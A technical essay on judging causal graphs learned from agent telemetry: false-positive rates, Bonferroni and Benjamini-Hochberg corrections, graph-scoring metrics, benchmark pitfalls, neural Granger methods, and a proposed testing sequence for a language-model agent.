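If 20 components have no influence on one another, testing all 380 ordered pairs at the five percent level would produce about 19 false arrows. Papadopoulos and Psannis measured a false positive rate of 11.8 percent in the congestion game after dropping the training transient, which would produce about 45 false arrows. In the Public Goods Game with the transient left in, they measured a rate of 100 percent, which would produce a false arrow for every one of the 380 pairs.

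These numbers are averages. If the 380 tests were independent, testing at the five percent level would usually produce between 11 and 27 false arrows. The count varies more when tests share signals, because one odd signal can produce many false arrows at once. A graph with 25 arrows could therefore come from a system in which no signal influences another.

Now suppose that 19 of the pairs have real links and that the test detects 80 percent of them. It finds 15.2 real arrows on average, and it adds 5 percent of the other 361 pairs, or 18.05 false ones:

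$$\text{precision} = \frac{15.2}{15.2 + 18.05} \approx 0.46.$$

More than half of the arrows are false, even though the test works as designed. With a false-positive rate of 11.8 percent, precision falls to 26 percent. If 95 of the pairs had real links, precision at the five percent level would be 84 percent. Precision depends on how common real links are, which the analyst usually doesn't know in advance.

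### Correcting for many tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 380 pairs, a pair gets an arrow only if its p-value is below 0.05/380, or about 0.00013, which keeps the chance of any false arrow at 5 percent or less.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false arrows among those reported to a chosen level q:

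1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m.
3. Report the k pairs with the smallest p-values.

The guarantee holds if the tests are independent, and under some forms of dependence. The table gives approximate averages for the example with 19 real links, assuming a one-lag test on a long record.

| Rule | Real arrows found | False arrows | Precision |
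|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 5 percent threshold | 15.2 | 18.1 | 46% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, q = 10 percent | 7.6 | 0.8 | 91% |
| Bonferroni | 2.9 | 0.05 | 98% |

With a Bonferroni correction, almost every arrow in the graph is trustworthy, but the graph misses 16 of the 19 real links. That may be acceptable to someone choosing a few arrows to test in expensive experiments, but not to someone who wants to know whether two components are independent.

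In a surrogate test with 200 shuffled copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, or about 0.005, so no arrow could pass a Bonferroni correction. Passing would require at least 7,599 copies for each pair. With 200 copies, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at q = 10 percent yields either no arrows or at least 19.

Neither correction helps when the p-values are wrong. When two unconnected agents drift during training, the estimated transfer entropy between them can be so far above the value for every shuffled copy that using more copies and a stricter threshold would not remove the false arrow.

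### Scoring a graph against the truth

Analysts who know the true graph can measure a learned graph's errors with the *structural Hamming distance*, the number of pairs on which the two graphs differ through a missing, extra or reversed arrow. Some benchmarks divide this distance by the number of real arrows, so an empty graph scores 1 and a better graph scores lower. The uncorrected test in the example misses 3.8 arrows and adds 18.05 false ones, so it scores 1.15, which is worse than an empty graph. Plain accuracy is even less informative, since an empty graph gets 95 percent of the pairs right.

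Counting errors also treats them all alike. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, give an example with five variables, in which X₁ influences X₂, and both influence Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. One estimated graph adds a false arrow from Y₁ to Y₂, and another only reverses the arrow between X₁ and X₂. Both have a Hamming distance of 1 from the true graph.

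The two mistakes affect predictions of interventions very differently. A standard way to predict the effect of setting a variable is to compare cases in which that variable's direct causes had the same values. The false arrow from Y₁ to Y₂ only makes the analyst hold Y₁ constant unnecessarily. The reversed arrow removes X₁ from the causes of X₂, so the analyst no longer corrects for X₁, which drives both X₂ and the three Ys.

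The *structural intervention distance* counts the ordered pairs for which a graph can give a wrong prediction of this kind. It is 0 for the graph with the extra arrow and 8 for the graph with the reversed one. *A continuous Structural Intervention Distance to compare Causal Graphs* (2023) replaces this count with a distance calculated partly from recorded data, so it also reflects the size of the errors.

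The structural intervention distance doesn't measure whether a graph stays empty, because it is zero whenever an estimated graph contains every real arrow, however many false ones it adds, as Peters and Bühlmann proved. With 20 components and 19 real arrows, an estimate could contain 171 false arrows and still get a perfect score. False arrows add variables to hold constant when predicting effects, which does no harm with unlimited data but can make the predictions very imprecise on a short log. The measure also doesn't allow loops, so a system with feedback needs a separate node for each component at each time step.

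### When two graphs agree

An arrow that appears in both the learned graph and the Granger graph can still be false, because the two methods can make the same mistakes. In the example, the odds that a random pair has a real link are 1 to 19. An arrow from the five percent test multiplies those odds by 80/5, or 16, which raises the probability of a real link to 46 percent, the test's precision. If a second method had the same error rates and erred independently, agreement would multiply the odds by 16 again and raise the probability to 93 percent. If the second method always made the same mistakes, the probability would stay at 46 percent. Hidden drivers, late timestamps and drift in a log affect both methods applied to it, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

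Dang, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *Effect-Level Validation for Causal Discovery in Interactive Telemetry*, asked whether fighting other players on the first day of a role-playing game makes people more likely to return the next day. Among 1,280 paying players, 89 percent of those who fought came back, compared with 65 percent of the others. But the players who fought had been more active beforehand.

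Dang and colleagues ran three discovery algorithms at seven thresholds each. The graphs differed from one another by one to four arrows, yet all 21 runs estimated that fighting raises the return rate by 17.4 percentage points. The estimates agreed because every graph implied adjusting only for whether the player had connected a cryptocurrency wallet.

The graphs showed the number of sessions and the number of battles against the computer as effects of fighting other players, although the game had recorded both beforehand. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that this direction is wrong. They repeated the estimate on 1,170 players among whom the two groups were comparable. The estimate was 13.9 points after adjusting for the wallet alone and 5.6 after adjusting for all four earlier measurements, the latter with a confidence interval that included zero.

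The proposed method, effect-level validation, evaluates the answer to a particular question instead of the whole graph. A graph qualifies if it determines which variables to adjust for and if the data contain comparable cases with and without the supposed cause. The estimate is then checked further with a placebo test that shuffles the supposed cause among the players, a test on random subsets, and a calculation of how strong a hidden driver would have to be to explain the effect, among other checks.

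Dang and colleagues simulated systems with known effects to find out how much these checks can establish. Without a hidden driver, only 10 percent of the runs that passed every check were wrong by more than five points. With a hidden driver, 96.7 percent of runs passed every check, and all of those were wrong, by 13.9 points on average. More data made the checks more misleading. As the sample grew from 500 to 5,000, the share of runs that passed rose from 76 to 98 percent, while the error stayed about the same.

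Like tests that use shuffled surrogates, the placebo test misses a hidden driver because shuffling the supposed cause breaks its connection to both the driver and the outcome. The placebo effect is therefore near zero whether the original estimate is right or wrong.

Similarity to the true graph also didn't reliably indicate an accurate effect. Of the runs with a low Hamming distance, 51.1 percent gave an effect that was off by more than five points. An engineer who can intervene on an agent should therefore score a graph by what happens when someone changes a component, and effect-level checks are mainly for people who can't intervene.

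### What simulated benchmarks can reward

In simulated data, the variances of the signals can reveal the causal order. Suppose X has variance 1, Y is X plus independent noise with variance 1, and Z is Y plus independent noise with variance 1. The variances are then 1, 2 and 3, so sorting the signals by variance recovers the causal order without any causal analysis. Recording X in small enough units would break this match, because smaller units increase X's variance.

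Standardizing every signal to variance 1 is a simple way to check for this. *CausalCompass* (Yi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work on data without a time order, in which some methods became much less accurate after standardization. In its own tests on time series, standardization barely changed most methods' scores, but it raised the score of one neural method, NTS-NOTEARS, from 56 to nearly 100 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Rescaling every signal to the range from 0 to 1 instead lowered the score of another neural method, CUTS, from 95 to 59 in the same system.

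Neither kind of rescaling changes a causal link, so a good method shouldn't be this sensitive to either. Some benchmarks rank Granger arrows by the size of regression coefficients, which depends on the units. A Granger baseline should instead use the F statistic or Geweke's measure, which stay the same because a change of units multiplies both error variances by the same factor.

The way a benchmark sets thresholds can also inflate its scores. *TCD-Arena* (Stein, Penzel and colleagues, 2026) gives each method the threshold that minimizes its errors against the true graph. This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but it is impossible when the true graph is unknown, so the reported scores are best cases.

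### Do neural Granger methods do better?

Neural Granger methods replace linear regressions with neural networks. In cMLP, a separate network predicts each signal, and a penalty pushes the weights on its inputs towards zero. If all the weights on X in the network for Y reach zero, the method reports no arrow from X to Y. cLSTM does the same with recurrent networks. CUTS+ first narrows the candidate arrows with simple Granger tests, then trains a graph neural network that can also fill in missing readings.

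In *On the ability of Deep Neural Networks to Learn Granger Causality*, Sultan and Ombao (2025) train one network on all the signals, blank out X's past, and check whether the errors for Y grow. This worked well on small simulations, but they tested only three datasets for each three-signal structure. The comparison also differs from Granger's, which uses the best prediction possible without X. A network that has learned to rely on X may do badly without it even if another signal carries the same information. Blanking out random signals during training, which they also tried, should reduce this problem.

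The results of the two large benchmarks of 2026 seem to conflict on whether neural methods are better. Stein and colleagues tested ten methods under 33 violations of their assumptions, in about 30 million runs on systems of five or seven signals. For graphs that ignore the exact lag, the linear Granger method had the lowest average error of any single method, with a normalized Hamming distance of 0.330, compared with 0.358 and 0.440 for the two neural methods. PCMCI scored 0.447, hardly better than a plain table of lagged correlations at 0.453.

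Yi and colleagues tested eleven methods under eight violations and found that the best performers were usually neural. They object that the other benchmark started from linear systems and left out the main neural Granger methods. The two benchmarks' results are therefore compatible. NTS-NOTEARS, the only neural method in both, did worse on average than linear Granger in each.

The table gives some of Yi and colleagues' results for linear systems with ten signals and 1,000 steps. The score, in percent, is roughly a method's average precision as its threshold loosens, and guessing would score 11.

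| Method | No violation | Changing noise variance | Changing links | Trend and seasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Granger | 96 | 40 | 30 | 27 |
| Sparse linear Granger | 100 | 57 | 32 | 13 |
| cMLP | 100 | 38 | 54 | 18 |
| cLSTM | 100 | 49 | 34 | 24 |
| CUTS+ | 100 | 98 | 50 | 17 |

Each figure is an average over only five simulated datasets, and many vary widely from one dataset to another. The systems in the last column have exponentially distributed noise, and those in the other columns have Gaussian noise.

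CUTS+ handled changes in noise variance very well. Trends and seasons are closer to the shared drift of learning agents, and every method did badly on them. These results give no reason to think that a neural network would have avoided the false links between agents that never met. A network that predicts well may even use shared drift more efficiently.

Some of the advantage of neural methods has little to do with nonlinearity. When Yi and colleagues removed the nonlinear parts of cMLP, it did slightly better on linear systems. Removing the penalty on unnecessary inputs made it much worse, so a linear baseline should also include such a penalty. For nonlinear systems, the networks need their nonlinear parts and a neural baseline is worth adding, although in one comparison cMLP took about 200 seconds and linear Granger took about one.

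### A test sequence for one agent

The steps below start with checks that need only logs and end with interventions. Researchers have tried most of these steps somewhere, but nobody seems to have run all of them on one language-model agent.

Engineers should first log when the agent's model, prompt, tools or exploration rate changed, which messages each component read, and when it wrote its own messages. They should also record how they processed the signals, since Zheng and colleagues warn that scaling, grouping values into categories and dropping variables can alter the graph. Papadopoulos and Psannis used a known exploration schedule to find the end of the training transient, and Dang and colleagues used the order of measurements to rule out some arrows. For deployed language-model agents, this step is a proposal.

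The next step is to test null pairs, which are pairs of components that cannot have influenced each other. Papadopoulos and Psannis did this with learning agents in games, and the same test could be run on both the Granger graph and the learned graph of a language-model agent. An engineer can take each of the 20 components from a different run and combine them into one artificial log, in which all 380 possible arrows are false. If the Granger test produces about 19 arrows and the learned graph contains 60, the learned graph has more false arrows, however plausible they look. If both methods repeatedly produce the same arrow on such logs, that arrow is an artifact of both.

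One artificial log is not enough to measure an error rate precisely. Papadopoulos and Psannis needed 2,000 null pairs to measure a rate to within about one percentage point, and they note that 200 pairs can't distinguish 6 percent from 5. A low rate also doesn't rule out every artifact, because combining separate runs removes whatever was peculiar to one run, such as a slow server, and the false arrows it causes would not appear in the artificial log. Combining runs of the same task does preserve the effect of the task's difficulty.

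The engineer then adds links of known strength to the null pairs, a step that researchers have also tried only in games. If both methods find most of the added links, a missing arrow is evidence against a link at least that strong, but if they find few, it is weak evidence. The added links should cover several delays, because a method tuned to one-step copying may miss slower influence.

Varying the delays and the sampling rate shows which arrows depend on timing. The engineer shifts one component's timestamps by the largest plausible error, reruns both methods, and then repeats the analysis with every second reading removed. An arrow that reverses or disappears needs better timing data before anyone relies on it. Theory and simulations support this check, but applying it to agent logs is a proposal. The number of lags also affects accuracy. In Stein and colleagues' simulations, linear Granger's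 error rose from 0.330 to 0.636 with too few lags, but only to 0.358 with too many.

The next step is to split the log by regime, for example at each change of task or prompt. Economists have long compared periods this way, and Papadopoulos and Psannis compared stages of training, but for deployed agents this is again a proposal. An arrow that appears in the whole log but in none of the parts may come from differences between the regimes, or it may be a real link that the parts are too short to detect. If a test has an 80 percent chance of finding a link in the whole log, it has only about a 29 percent chance in each quarter of it. The engineer can distinguish the two explanations by giving each regime its own baseline level in the model and testing the whole log again.

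The last step is to test a random sample of reported and absent arrows by intervention. For each pair of components, the engineer changes the first, replays the system several times, and measures whether the second changes more than it does after a random change of similar size. If the graph is supposed to show direct links, the engineer must hold any components in between fixed. Researchers have replayed agents and patched models, but comparing a learned graph of a language-model agent with a Granger graph on a random sample of pairs is a proposal.

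Testing a small sample of arrows leaves a lot of uncertainty about the whole graph. If the engineer tests 20 of a graph's 33 arrows and 9 are real, the graph's precision could be anywhere from about 23 to 68 percent. If the engineer also tests 20 of the 347 possible arrows the graph omits and finds no real links, the graph could still be missing as many as 48.

The most efficient way to compare the learned graph with the Granger graph is to check pairs on which they disagree, because pairs on which they agree can't favor either. If the learned graph is right about 15 of 20 randomly chosen disagreements, it is probably better, but being right about 11 wouldn't yet justify its extra complexity.

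The sample should still include arrows that appear in both graphs, since only an intervention can expose an artifact that the graphs share. If repeated changes to the first component have no effect on the second, the engineer should look for a common driver or a clock error. A backup route could also hide a real influence, so it is worth blocking the likely routes before deleting the arrow.
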